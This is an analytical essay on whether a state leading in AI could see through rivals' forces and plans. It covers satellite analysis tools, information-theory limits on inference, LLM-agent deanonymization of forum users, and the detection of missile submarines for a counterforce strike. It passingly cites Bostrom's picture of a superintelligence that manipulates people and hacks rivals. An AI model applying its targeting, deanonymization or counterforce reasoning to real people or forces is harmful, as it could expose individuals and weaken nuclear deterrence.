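# Intelligence superiority from an AI lead: can a state make its rivals transparent, and would that be decisive?

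## What strategic transparency means and why it might be decisive

Strategic transparency is a condition in which one state knows another's forces, plans and weaknesses accurately, and soon enough to act on it. Governments have long had partial transparency from sources such as intercepted orders, photographs of shipyards and defectors' accounts of war plans. Artificial intelligence has revived interest in complete transparency because software can now read far more signals, images, stolen files and public records than any staff of analysts could. A state well ahead in AI (the leader) might use that software to see most of what a state behind it (the laggard) is trying to hide. Some writers think this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals without suffering unacceptable harm.

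### From collection to action

Intelligence work starts with collection, the gathering of raw data, which agencies sort by source. Signals intelligence intercepts communications and other emissions, such as the pulses of an air-defence radar. Imagery comes from satellites, aircraft and drones, and American agencies class it as geospatial intelligence. Human intelligence comes from recruited agents, defectors and other people with access. Cyber access means breaking into a rival's computers, where a spy may find the rival's actual plans rather than just signs of them. Open-source intelligence draws on public or commercially sold information, such as company filings, signals from ship-tracking beacons and satellite pictures.

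Commercial imagery has changed most. Ifri (2026), a French research institute, points out that until the early 2010s only states could get frequent satellite pictures of the same place at a resolution of about a metre. Private companies now compete to sell them. One of them, Planet Labs, operates about 200 satellites that together can photograph much of the Earth every day, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

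Every source misses something. A satellite can count the bombers on an airfield but cannot show what orders their crews have. An intercept can reveal the orders, but only if someone transmits them. So the second stage, analysis, has to combine sources and turn raw data into judgments, such as that a shape is a missile launcher, that it belongs to a certain brigade, and that the brigade has left its garrison at a time of year when it does not normally train. The judgment then has to reach someone who can decide what to do, and the decision has to reach someone who can carry it out.

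Delay at any point can make the whole intelligence effort worthless. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes how the US National Security Agency reduced delays in Iraq in 2007, when roadside bombs were killing soldiers. Its Real Time Regional Gateway combined intercepted signals with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground. Because the agency processed the data in the war zone, information reached soldiers in hours or even minutes instead of days or weeks.

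Soldiers call the steps of a strike a kill chain: find a target, locate it exactly, track it, strike it, and check the result. A target that moves limits the time available for these steps. Suppose a mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a missile, stops for half an hour between moves. A satellite photographs it ten minutes after it parks, analysts need fifteen minutes to recognise it and fix its coordinates, and the attacker's missile takes twenty minutes to arrive. The missile lands fifteen minutes after the launcher has left, even though nobody made a mistake. To hit the launcher, the attacker must shorten a step or keep it in view while it drives.

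### Where AI comes in

AI has entered this process mainly at analysis, because that is where the shortage was. Adams's *Managing Big Data in Defense* quotes Robert Cardillo, who directed the NGA from 2014 to 2019, as saying that it would take eight million analysts to read by hand the commercial satellite imagery expected over the next twenty years. FedScoop reported another speech in which he said six million. Both figures far exceed the agency's whole workforce of a little over 15,000, and the amount of data keeps growing. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, cites a near tripling of the geospatial data coming to NGA analysts as the reason for one of the agency's modernisation programmes.

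The best-known American response is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 and whose imagery side the NGA now runs. Its computer-vision models scan incoming pictures, mark objects of military interest and flag unusual activity for analysts. In *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (2026), the agency's deputy director told a congressional subcommittee that the programme had more than 30,000 active users and produced millions of detections. Military commands reported that it cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. Other automated tools, which look for changes between pictures or pick out features, do about 30% of basic analytic work.

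The savings in labour can be larger for a narrow task. In 2003 the US cell that chose urgent targets in Iraq had more than two thousand people. An Army team at Fort Bragg matched its performance with twenty, as Whitworth said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). In an exercise, another unit went from sensing a target to engaging it in minutes, where it had once needed hours. These gains in speed and labour count for little if the detections are wrong. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the programme's achievements models that meet or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, though recognising a truck is still some way short of knowing why it is there.

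Analysts need other sources for that, and the agency is moving in that direction. Its current director, Michele Bredenkamp, wants a "data agency" that looks beyond maps and images and combines several kinds of intelligence, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). Commanders' software is merging too. By September 2026, the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing military data, according to an AI chief quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

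AI is also starting to affect collection. A satellite can look at only a small part of its track in detail, so planners have to choose where to point it. If software can estimate where a missing unit has probably gone, they can point the next satellite there, and the new picture improves the next estimate. Whitworth called the planning side of this "informed collection orchestration". Markham said the NGA was working with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, to bring Maven's tools into collection as well as into automatic target recognition.

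Chinese researchers are working on AI that can run a whole analysis rather than only recognise objects. In April 2026 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented the Air Target Agent System, described in The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026). When a user asks for an analysis of a port, a large language model splits the request into detecting ships, classifying them, analysing the docks and predicting traffic. It then assigns each task to a specialised program and runs several at once. In a port-monitoring test the system cut the time for an analysis from 342 seconds to 198, and the researchers reported that the task success rate rose from 70% to 90%. When one recognition model failed because the graphics processors were busy, the system found the fault and switched to another model without human help. A port is a fairly easy test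 because it doesn't move and most ships in it are not hiding. The work is clearly of military interest, since the journal that published it belongs to a university run by the aerospace force of the People's Liberation Army.

Related Chinese projects deal with the variety of the data. Pictures of the same object look different from a drone and from a satellite, or in ordinary light and on radar. *RingMo-Agent* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one model that reasons over images from several platforms and sensor types. *Earth-Agent* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent meant to cover much more of Earth observation than earlier systems, which, according to the paper, could handle only ordinary colour images, and only one or a few at a time. The contest also involves more than two countries. Poland's military has bought software from a domestic company, SATIM, to analyze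 radar satellite images automatically (Adamowski, *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*, 2026). Radar works at night and through cloud, but its images are hard for an untrained eye to read.

Private firms now sell this kind of analysis to the public. MizarVision, a company in Hangzhou, applies AI to Chinese and Western data. In early 2026, images credited to it circulated on social media, showing how many American aircraft of each type were at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* (2026) reports that American officials and experts disagree about how good such products are. MizarVision claims to have followed the American build-up around Venezuela "months in advance" of the operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro. The operation still surprised Beijing, which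 some analysts take as a sign that the firms exaggerate. But the firm may have seen the ships while nobody in Beijing knew what Washington would do with them.

### What there is to know

A state may want to know four things about a rival: where its forces are, what plans it has, what its leaders will decide, and where it is weak. Learning one of these does not mean learning the others.

The position of a force is a plain fact, but it goes out of date when the force moves. A plan lasts longer and usually exists in writing, so a spy can steal it. But general staffs write many plans that no government ever carries out, and having the document does not reveal whether the rival will use it. A rival may not know its own weaknesses. Grossman and Goldman mention the long-standing and critical software vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model found in the spring of 2026, some of which smaller,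 specialised models could find too. If the leading state found such a flaw in a rival's command network before the rival did, it would know of a weakness the rival had had no chance to hide.

Decisions are different again, because they may not have been made yet. Intelligence officers distinguish secrets, which are hidden facts that can be stolen, from mysteries, which are not yet settled. In *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, Nye, a political scientist who once chaired the US National Intelligence Council, gives the size of the warhead on the SS-20, a Soviet missile, as an example of a secret. He also shows how an apparently technical question can depend on events that have not happened. Analysts might estimate that Iran, relying on its own resources, would need about ten years to make a nuclear weapon. If the Soviet Union then breaks up, nuclear material and experts may reach Iran through black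 markets. The estimate no longer holds, and no document stolen from Iran could have given analysts the true date.

Some failures to foresee an action involve a secret rather than a mystery. People in Kyiv knew the purpose of Ukraine's 2024 incursion into the Russian region of Kursk. *The Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on battlefield intelligence, recalls that Russia's sensors could detect the Ukrainian forces and that Russia had plenty of raw data. Russian commanders still did not understand what the forces were for, because pictures of vehicles did not reveal their purpose.

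Transparency may not bring the leader power if it is mutual, or if the leader cannot act on what it learns. Transparency is mutual when each side can see the other, and one-sided when only the leader can see its rival. A state with the best AI models may still have its bases photographed by commercial satellites and its aircraft counted by a firm in Hangzhou. A government may also know where a submarine is but have nothing within range, or read a rival's war plan but find that any visible response would expose the source.

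### The argument for decisiveness

Put together, the case that an AI lead could produce decisive transparency has five premises:

1. A rival's forces, plans and weaknesses leave traces.
2. The leader can collect those traces.
3. AI can turn them into correct and timely knowledge.
4. The rival cannot restore concealment fast enough.
5. The leader can convert the knowledge into disarming or coercing the rival before the rival reacts.

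Premise 1 is about the traces that activity leaves in the world. Engines give off heat, headquarters send messages, factories order parts, and officials have habits. How much can in principle be inferred from these traces is partly a mathematical question. Premise 2 is about access, and better software does not by itself put a satellite overhead or a microphone in a room. AI contributes mostly to premise 3, which requires two qualities that can conflict, since an analyst who waits for a second image will be surer of the answer but the answer will be older.

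Premise 4 requires only that the rival's countermeasures come too late, even if they would eventually work. A state that learns it is being watched can hide true signs (denial), plant false ones (deception), disperse its forces, or move them more often.

Premise 5 is hardest to meet when the rival has nuclear weapons. Such a state normally tries to keep a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first strike. To disarm it, the leader would have to attack the weapons themselves (a counterforce strike), and a few missiles it had failed to find could do unacceptable harm. Coercion may be less demanding, since the leader might only have to show the rival that it knows where the missiles are and then make demands. But the rival would have to believe it, and the disclosure would also warn the rival that its missiles had been found.

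The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold for the same targets at the same time. They may well hold for some targets but not others. One could consistently accept the argument for tank columns in open desert but reject it for submarines, or accept it for everything a rival owns but reject it for what its president will do next week.

### Who has made it

Versions of the argument are much older than AI. *The Illusion of Transparency* traces the idea to Giulio Douhet, the Italian theorist of air power, who predicted a century ago that aircraft would make it impossible to hide on the battlefield or move forces covertly.

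The modern American version dates from the 1990s, after the Gulf War of 1991 had shown what satellites and precision weapons could do together. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, predicted that "information superiority" would become central to military operations, because precision strikes depended on connecting sensors to weapons. Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the idea its best-known form. He wrote the introduction to *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, edited by Libicki and Johnson (1995). The title referred to what a force would gain if it could collect information continuously, in all weather, and make sense of it as it arrived. In *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (Owens, 1996), he argued that sensors, communications and weapons which the services had bought separately were growing into a single system, and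 that this would produce a qualitative jump in how effectively force could be used. He relied on versions of premises 2, 3 and 5, but applied them to a battlefield and the forces on it, while the present argument extends to a rival's whole arsenal and its government's intentions.

The other half of the idea came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more capable than any human could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. Most later writers use a weaker definition. Seeing into rivals was only a small part of Bostrom's case, which also relied on the machine's ability to out-plan opponents, hack their computers, manipulate people and invent new technology.

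Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, connected the two halves in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared a lead in superintelligence to the technological gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in 1991. He thought such a lead could be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, partly because improved sensor networks and analysis might locate mobile launchers and the quietest nuclear submarines. Of the writers discussed here, he comes closest to asserting that all five premises hold against a major nuclear power.

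Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, published their version in September 2026. They call their goal analytic superiority, which they define as the advantage a military gets from collecting and processing data, building models and deploying them in its systems, while it degrades or denies an adversary's ability to do the same. The second half of that definition makes the advantage one-sided by design. They suggest keeping it that way by, for example, infiltrating an adversary's computing infrastructure and poisoning its data.

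Grossman and Goldman disagree with Aschenbrenner about what kind of lead matters. In their view, artificial general intelligence gives no advantage in war, and a good enough model already in use is better than a superior one still in the laboratory. They also stress that high-quality data about warfare is scarce, and that a bigger model does not solve this. If they are right, the state with the best AI may not be the one that knows its rival best. They end with a thought experiment in which one side gives its commanders and logistics the latest frontier models for a distant conflict, while the other puts small models on linked mobile phones and aims for an overwhelming analytic advantage in the first 24 hours. They leave the reader to decide which side would win.

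## What can be inferred from the traces a rival leaves

Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much evidence can reveal about a hidden fact. It is relevant to premise 1, that a rival's forces, plans and weaknesses leave traces, and to the part of premise 3 that depends on analysis. Its results hold for every analyst, human or machine, so they help show which tasks a better AI model would give the leader an advantage in and which it could not.

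### Measuring what the evidence contains

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a question with M equally likely answers has log₂ M bits. If an observer knows only that a mobile launcher is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 shelters, its location has about 10 bits of entropy. Finding it would take about ten yes-or-no answers, each ruling out half the remaining shelters.

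When some possibilities are more likely than others, entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of each possibility. If the crew spends half its nights in ten favourite shelters and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 990, an observer who knows this habit has about 7.6 bits of uncertainty, more than two bits less than if all the shelters were equally likely, even without satellite pictures.

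Mutual information is the amount by which evidence reduces entropy, on average. Evidence that always narrows 1,000 shelters to about 62 supplies 4 bits. The data processing inequality then limits what an analyst can do with it. If V is the hidden fact, Y the evidence and V̂ the analyst's conclusion, and the conclusion depends on the fact only through the evidence, then

I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; Y)

where I stands for mutual information. Analysts can enlarge the evidence, filter it or feed it to a model, and each step will preserve the information about the shelter or lose some of it. No step can add any. If a blurred photograph fits a launcher and a fuel lorry equally well, an AI model may turn it into a sharp picture of a launcher, but the added detail comes from other pictures the model learned from. Those pictures count as evidence too. A model trained on years of the rival's deployments may therefore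 get more out of the same photograph than a newcomer could, without breaking the rule.

Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a simple form for M equally likely possibilities. With information in bits, it reads

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

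For 4 bits of evidence and 1,000 shelters, the right-hand side is 1 − 5/9.97, or about 0.5, so any analyst will name the wrong shelter at least about half the time, however powerful their computer.

Actual error rates can be much higher than this minimum. With the sensor that narrows the field to about 62 shelters every night, the analyst is wrong on more than 98% of nights. An informant who learns the exact shelter on 40% of nights, and nothing on the others, also supplies 4 bits on average, but the analyst is then wrong on only about 60% of nights. An attacker who can choose the date would much prefer the informant, because the attacker could wait for a night when the informant had learned the exact shelter.

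The attacker also may not need to know the exact shelter. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of the inequality for answers that only have to be close. If one weapon can destroy ten neighbouring shelters, the analyst only has to pick the right group out of 100, and the minimum error rate falls from a half to a quarter. So bigger or more numerous weapons can partly make up for missing information.

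### Computing power and usable information

The data processing inequality does not account for how hard the evidence is to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's terms, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But an analyst who cannot decrypt them learns almost nothing. The paper therefore defines a measure of usable information, which depends on the prediction methods an observer can run. By that measure, computation does create information, because decryption raises the usable amount from roughly zero to everything in the plain text.

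The theoretical case for an AI lead rests largely on this difference. Two states with identical archives of intercepts and pictures have the same Shannon information, but the state with better models may be able to use far more of it, and may get new results from old data. How much it gains depends on whether its analysts were short of data or short of the means to read it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) expected to need millions more analysts than it had for satellite imagery, so the means to read it were plainly the larger shortage there. Data is probably the larger shortage when the target is the thoughts of a small circle of leaders who write little down.

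### Rare targets and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose analysts divide an area into a million image tiles, and 100 of those tiles contain one launcher each. A detector flags 99% of the tiles that contain a launcher and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It finds 99 launchers but also flags about 1,000 empty tiles, so only about 9% of its alarms are real, even though it classifies 99.9% of all tiles correctly.

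Statisticians call this last figure precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of tiles with a launcher, TPR the share of launchers the detector finds, and FPR the share of empty tiles it flags. When p is as small as one in 10,000, FPR matters most. Raising TPR from 99% to 100% would reveal one more launcher, while cutting FPR to a tenth of its value would raise precision from 9% to about 50%.

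*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020) describes a real search in which most detections were false alarms. Marcum and colleagues ran a detector for air-defence missile sites over about 90,000 square kilometres of China's south-east coast. It picked out about 2,100 candidate locations in an area with 16 known sites, or some 130 candidates for each site. The detector was still useful. People needed about 42 minutes on average to review the candidates, while searching the whole area by eye would have taken 81 times as long, and two of the 16 sites were new discoveries. The false alarms did little harm because the sites stayed where they were and people could dismiss a wrong candidate at a glance. They would have been a serious problem for an attacker that had to send a missile to each candidate, or whose targets might drive away during those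 42 minutes.

A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The table shows the effect of requiring both sensors to flag the same tile before raising an alarm, when each has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Rule for an alarm | Launchers found, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
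| Two sensors agree, errors independent | 98 | about 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors agree, but a tenth of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 98 | about 100 | 49% |
| Two sensors agree, errors independent, each catches only 70% of launchers | 49 | about 1 | 98% |

Two sensors are independent here if, once we know what is in the tile, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. A radar and a heat sensor may not be independent, since a lorry of the right size with a warm engine could mislead both, and a rival can build decoys to do the same. The follow-up to the Chinese search trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles and combined their results. That should help, but all the detectors use the same kind of photograph, so cloud or camouflage may cause several to fail at once.

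The last row shows that requiring agreement reduces false alarms but also misses real launchers. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) finds the same tradeoff in systems that flag a person when enough attributes match. Each additional match required cuts false alarms very fast, but beyond a certain point it also loses true targets. The strict rule leaves 51 launchers off the list, which is acceptable to an analyst who wants a reliable list of some launchers but not to a planner who wants to disarm a nuclear rival.

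Combining detectors can make their alerts less reliable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high. More sources help only if the rule for combining them suits how rare the target is.

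### Missing traces and random choices

Some facts leave no trace that available sensors can detect. A sealed missile canister may look the same from above whether it is full or empty, in which case more and sharper photographs would not show which it is. A spy, a radiation detector or a maintenance record might reveal the contents, but by providing new evidence rather than better analysis. A concession that a president has privately decided to make and told no one about also leaves no trace for sensors to detect.

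Other facts cannot be inferred because they do not exist yet. Suppose the launcher's commander draws a shelter by lot each evening. Before the draw, nobody can have better than a one-in-1,000 chance of guessing the shelter, however long they have studied the commander. After the draw, the launcher's engine, tyre tracks or radio may reveal the choice. Randomization therefore protects the launcher from forecasts but not from observation. It restores the bits of uncertainty that the crew lost by favouring certain shelters, and it forces the leader to start collecting again after every move.

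A large force may find drawing lots impractical, because scattered units and their supply convoys have to know the schedule in advance. It could instead use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long sequence of apparently random choices. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain that whether something looks random depends on the observer's computing resources. To anyone without the key and with only realistic computing power, a strong generator's output looks the same as true randomness. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it. The protection also depends on keeping the key secret. A spy who copied it could work out every shelter the force would use for the rest of the year, which pattern analysis would not have revealed.

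### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Another reason chaotic processes are hard to predict is that small errors in an observer's knowledge of the present grow exponentially. Every measurement has limited precision, so the error eventually makes the forecast useless. Heninger and Johnson (2023) used this to argue, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, that some abilities have a ceiling no intelligence can pass. Large improvements in accuracy extend the forecast only modestly. If errors double every five days, a measurement a thousand times more accurate adds about fifty days, because an error grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings.

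AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. Neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them typically grow large in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would soon stop matching the original. If so, a leading state could not predict a foreign president's decision next month by simulating the president's brain.

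That conclusion does not make people unpredictable in every respect. A president who has wanted a piece of territory for twenty years will still want it tomorrow, whatever individual neurons do. AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument can seem to prove too much, since people do sometimes predict one another. It answers that the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic, and that the statistics of behaviour can be stable even when the details are not.

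Critics replied that if chaos ruled out effective long-range plans, it would rule out human plans too. They also objected to the group's main example, pinball. Nobody can predict the ball's path after a few bounces, but expert players can keep it in play for a very long time by catching it on the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable. Similarly, an intelligence agency that can look at a road every hour doesn't need to forecast a month of traffic on it.

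Sotala also points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that the existence of a limit on prediction doesn't show that people are near it. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theory, which made real expertise possible. AI models trained on about forty years of observations now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, though one older estimate held that forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of observations.

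*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The training data leave out small, fast movements of air, where errors grow quickest, so the models learn the average effect of these movements on large weather patterns but not the errors. In the paper's tests, versions of one model, Pangu-Weather, with shorter time steps produced forecasts that behaved more like the real atmosphere but stayed useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with the longest step.

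Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested the supposed two-week limit directly. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, another AI weather model, until its output matched the actual weather in 2020. Its forecasts then showed some skill for at least 33 days, whereas Heninger and Johnson had called simulations useless after about ten. But finding those starting conditions required knowing the later weather, and nobody yet knows how to find them in real time. Some of the adjustments also seem to have corrected GraphCast's own faults, since they improved a second model's forecasts much less.

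Progress in weather forecasting is a reason to be cautious about declaring any particular forecast impossible. But the models predict large patterns and leave out gusts. An AI model might likewise learn that a missile brigade disperses when a crisis reaches a certain stage, but be unable to predict which shelters it will use. Weather models also struggle with extremes that have no precedent in their training data. AI models may have the same trouble with the decisions that matter most to a rival state, such as whether to start a war, because these are rare.

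Feedback is also scarcer. In a list reproduced by Sotala, the psychologist James Shanteau put photo interpreters, weather forecasters and chess masters among the professions that develop reliable expertise, and intelligence analysts, stock brokers and parole officers among those that do not. He attributed the difference to whether the task repeats and the expert soon learns if the answer was right. An AI model trained on intelligence judgments would face the same shortage of clear outcomes, although it could draw on many more past cases than one analyst sees in a career.

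### The case for a superhuman analyst

The best argument that AI could still make a rival much more transparent is that it could combine pieces of evidence that are useless separately. Suppose an intercepted message gives the code name of the shelter where a launcher is hidden tonight, and a stolen table matches code names to places. If the code names were assigned at random, each document alone gives zero bits of information about the launcher's location, but together they give all 10 bits needed to find it. If the documents sit in different agencies' archives, nobody may ever put them together, but a system that reads both archives might. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the combined evidence already contained the answer.

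Clues that reveal little on their own can also identify someone when combined. Earlier research cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether AI agents could identify people from ordinary text. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of their posts, and asked agents with web search to identify them. The agents correctly identified 226 users, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. At that price, a state could try to identify the people behind 100,000 anonymous accounts for at most $400,000.

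A separate test matched Hacker News accounts to a pool of LinkedIn profiles. When researchers tuned an older method so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 0.1% of the true matches, while a method built on language models found 45%. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the most likely candidates, since a search on similarity alone found only 4.4%.

These results probably overstate how well this would work against a careful rival. The users had been willing to publish their identities, and Lermen and colleagues warn that such profiles are easier to identify than most anonymous ones. They also stress that the agents used the same signals a skilled investigator would notice. The agents' advantage was that they cost less. That may be enough for a state, because human investigators are too expensive to use on every conscript, contractor and truck driver connected with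 a missile force, and some of these people may be less careful than their commanders.

A good analyst can also choose what to collect next. The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one bit, and a badly chosen question yields much less. "Is the launcher in shelter 417?" yields about a hundredth of a bit on average, because the answer will nearly always be no. "Did it leave by the northern gate?" may yield close to a whole bit. If the answer is yes, the satellite search can be limited to the northern half of the area, and the next question can be about a fork in the northern road. Software that tracks every remaining possibility could pick such questions faster than a planning staff, as long as it has sensors that can collect the information needed to answer them.

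### What a rival can and cannot keep hidden

How long a fact stays true matters as much as how visible it is. Suppose a source supplies a tenth of a bit of independent evidence each day. Over a hundred days, it could supply the roughly 10 bits needed to locate a hidden factory among 1,000 possible sites. The same source is almost useless against a launcher that moves at random among 1,000 shelters every night, because each move makes the earlier evidence out of date. To find the launcher, the leader would have to collect about 10 bits between moves.

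Premise 1 is therefore strongest for things that are large, lasting or connected to many people, such as factories, bases, the number of missiles built, and an army's organisation and habits. Few of these can function for years without using power, moving goods and employing people who talk. Written plans and software flaws can also be inferred in principle, because the text or code already contains them. The obstacles are getting access to that text or code and, if the rival encrypts its files, having enough computing power to decrypt them.

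Mobile forces are an intermediate case. They leave traces, but a state can locate them only if it collects and interprets those traces before the forces move again. Unexpressed intentions and the contents of identical containers stay hidden until a new source reveals them. If a rival's government has not yet made a decision, an analyst can only estimate the odds of each option. If the government will choose by a fair random draw, the analyst can't predict the result any better than the government can.

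## Finding missile submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that no enemy can find them all at once. Silos and airfields are fixed, and from 1960 American satellites could photograph them across the whole Soviet Union. A submarine on patrol or a launcher on a forest road survives mainly because the attacker does not know where it is. If even a few survive a first strike, the state can still retaliate, so these forces are the hardest test of premises 2 to 4, on collection, analysis and concealment.

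The leader would need to find nearly all of a rival's missile submarines and mobile missiles. Suppose the rival has 30 submarines and launchers on patrol, and the leader has an independent 95% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, and an average of 1.5 would escape. If the chance of finding each is 99%, the chance of finding all 30 rises to 74%. To have a 90% chance of finding them all, the leader needs about a 99.65% chance of finding each.

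In practice the misses would probably come in groups. For example, a new kind of netting that defeats the leader's software would hide every launcher under it. The leader would then find all 30 launchers more often than 21% of the time, but when it failed, it would miss many more of them. Even one miss could be a catastrophe, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in November 2025.

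### Listening for submarines

Seawater absorbs radar, most radio waves and most light, so navies search mainly with sound. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, or hydrophones, to pick up a submarine's machinery and propeller. Background noise in the sea limits its range, and that noise is growing with merchant traffic. In open water the intensity of a sound falls with the square of the distance, so if a submarine's noise is cut to a tenth, a hydrophone can detect it from only about a third as far away. Each hydrophone then covers a tenth of the area, and the navy needs ten times as many to search the same waters.

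Sound can travel hundreds of miles in one layer of the deep ocean, called the "deep sound channel". Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises, and it bends back towards the layer where it is slowest. During the Cold War the US Navy exploited this with a network of seabed hydrophones, the Sound Surveillance System. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the network gave a submarine's rough position, and attack submarines and patrol aircraft then closed in. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to sail between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to threaten the United States, and the Americans knew where to wait. Some American submarines trailed a Soviet one for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the vessels they were following at least three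 times.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced submarines with longer-range missiles. These submarines could stay close to home, protected by the Soviet navy and in waters too shallow for the deep sound channel. The United States responded by towing long hydrophone arrays behind ships, using temporary arrays that it could lay quickly and, reportedly, tapping Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Analysts combined the intelligence from these sources in a daily report on where the submarines were. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said his staff could "do a body count and know exactly where they were".

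The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines is the best evidence that a leader can make a submarine fleet visible, and many civilian experts thought it impossible at the time. But Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and for years geography forced them through a narrow passage. No war ever tested the admiral's confidence, and Long and Green say only that many in the navy believed they could target a substantial portion of the fleet. The advantage has probably shrunk since. China's missile submarines are widely thought to be noisier than Russia's, but Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that they were not loud enough for the United States to be very sure of finding them when a crisis began.

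AI can help find submarines by picking fainter patterns out of the noise. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects this to extend the range of sonar, but he thinks submarines would keep their advantage if nothing else changed.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres, though navies keep the exact figures secret. At 100 kilometres, one ship covers about 31,000 square kilometres. To watch ten million square miles of ocean continuously, a navy would need more than 800 ships at that range, or about 3,300 at 50 kilometres. The pulse also reveals the searching ship's position, and the submarine can hear it from farther away than the ship can hear the echo. Russian and Chinese submarines patrol a smaller area, mostly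 near home, but a navy searching there would face hostile ships and aircraft.

A Chinese study reports a much more dramatic result, but it also depends on knowing roughly where to look. *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* (Chen, 2025) reports on an AI system for directing submarine hunts, designed by a team under Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute. The system combines data from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with water temperature and salinity. It adjusts the hunt as new data arrive instead of following a fixed search pattern. According to the study, it could leave a submarine with only a 5% chance of escape.

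However, helicopters have a short range, and each buoy covers only a small patch of sea. This kind of hunt can start only when the hunters are already near the submarine and can fly safely above it. The 5% chance of escape therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of finding a submarine somewhere in the Pacific. Even if each of ten submarines had only a 5% chance of escaping, at least one would escape about 40% of the time.

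### Wakes, lasers and underwater drones

Satellite radar does not penetrate seawater, but a fast submarine near the surface raises waves 10 to 20 centimetres in amplitude. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think a radar satellite might detect these waves, but only in the mode that keeps the beam on one small spot. Its operators would therefore already have to know where the submarine was. Satellites are attractive for searching a whole ocean without a starting point, but that requires the radar to scan a wide area, which makes its resolution about ten times worse.

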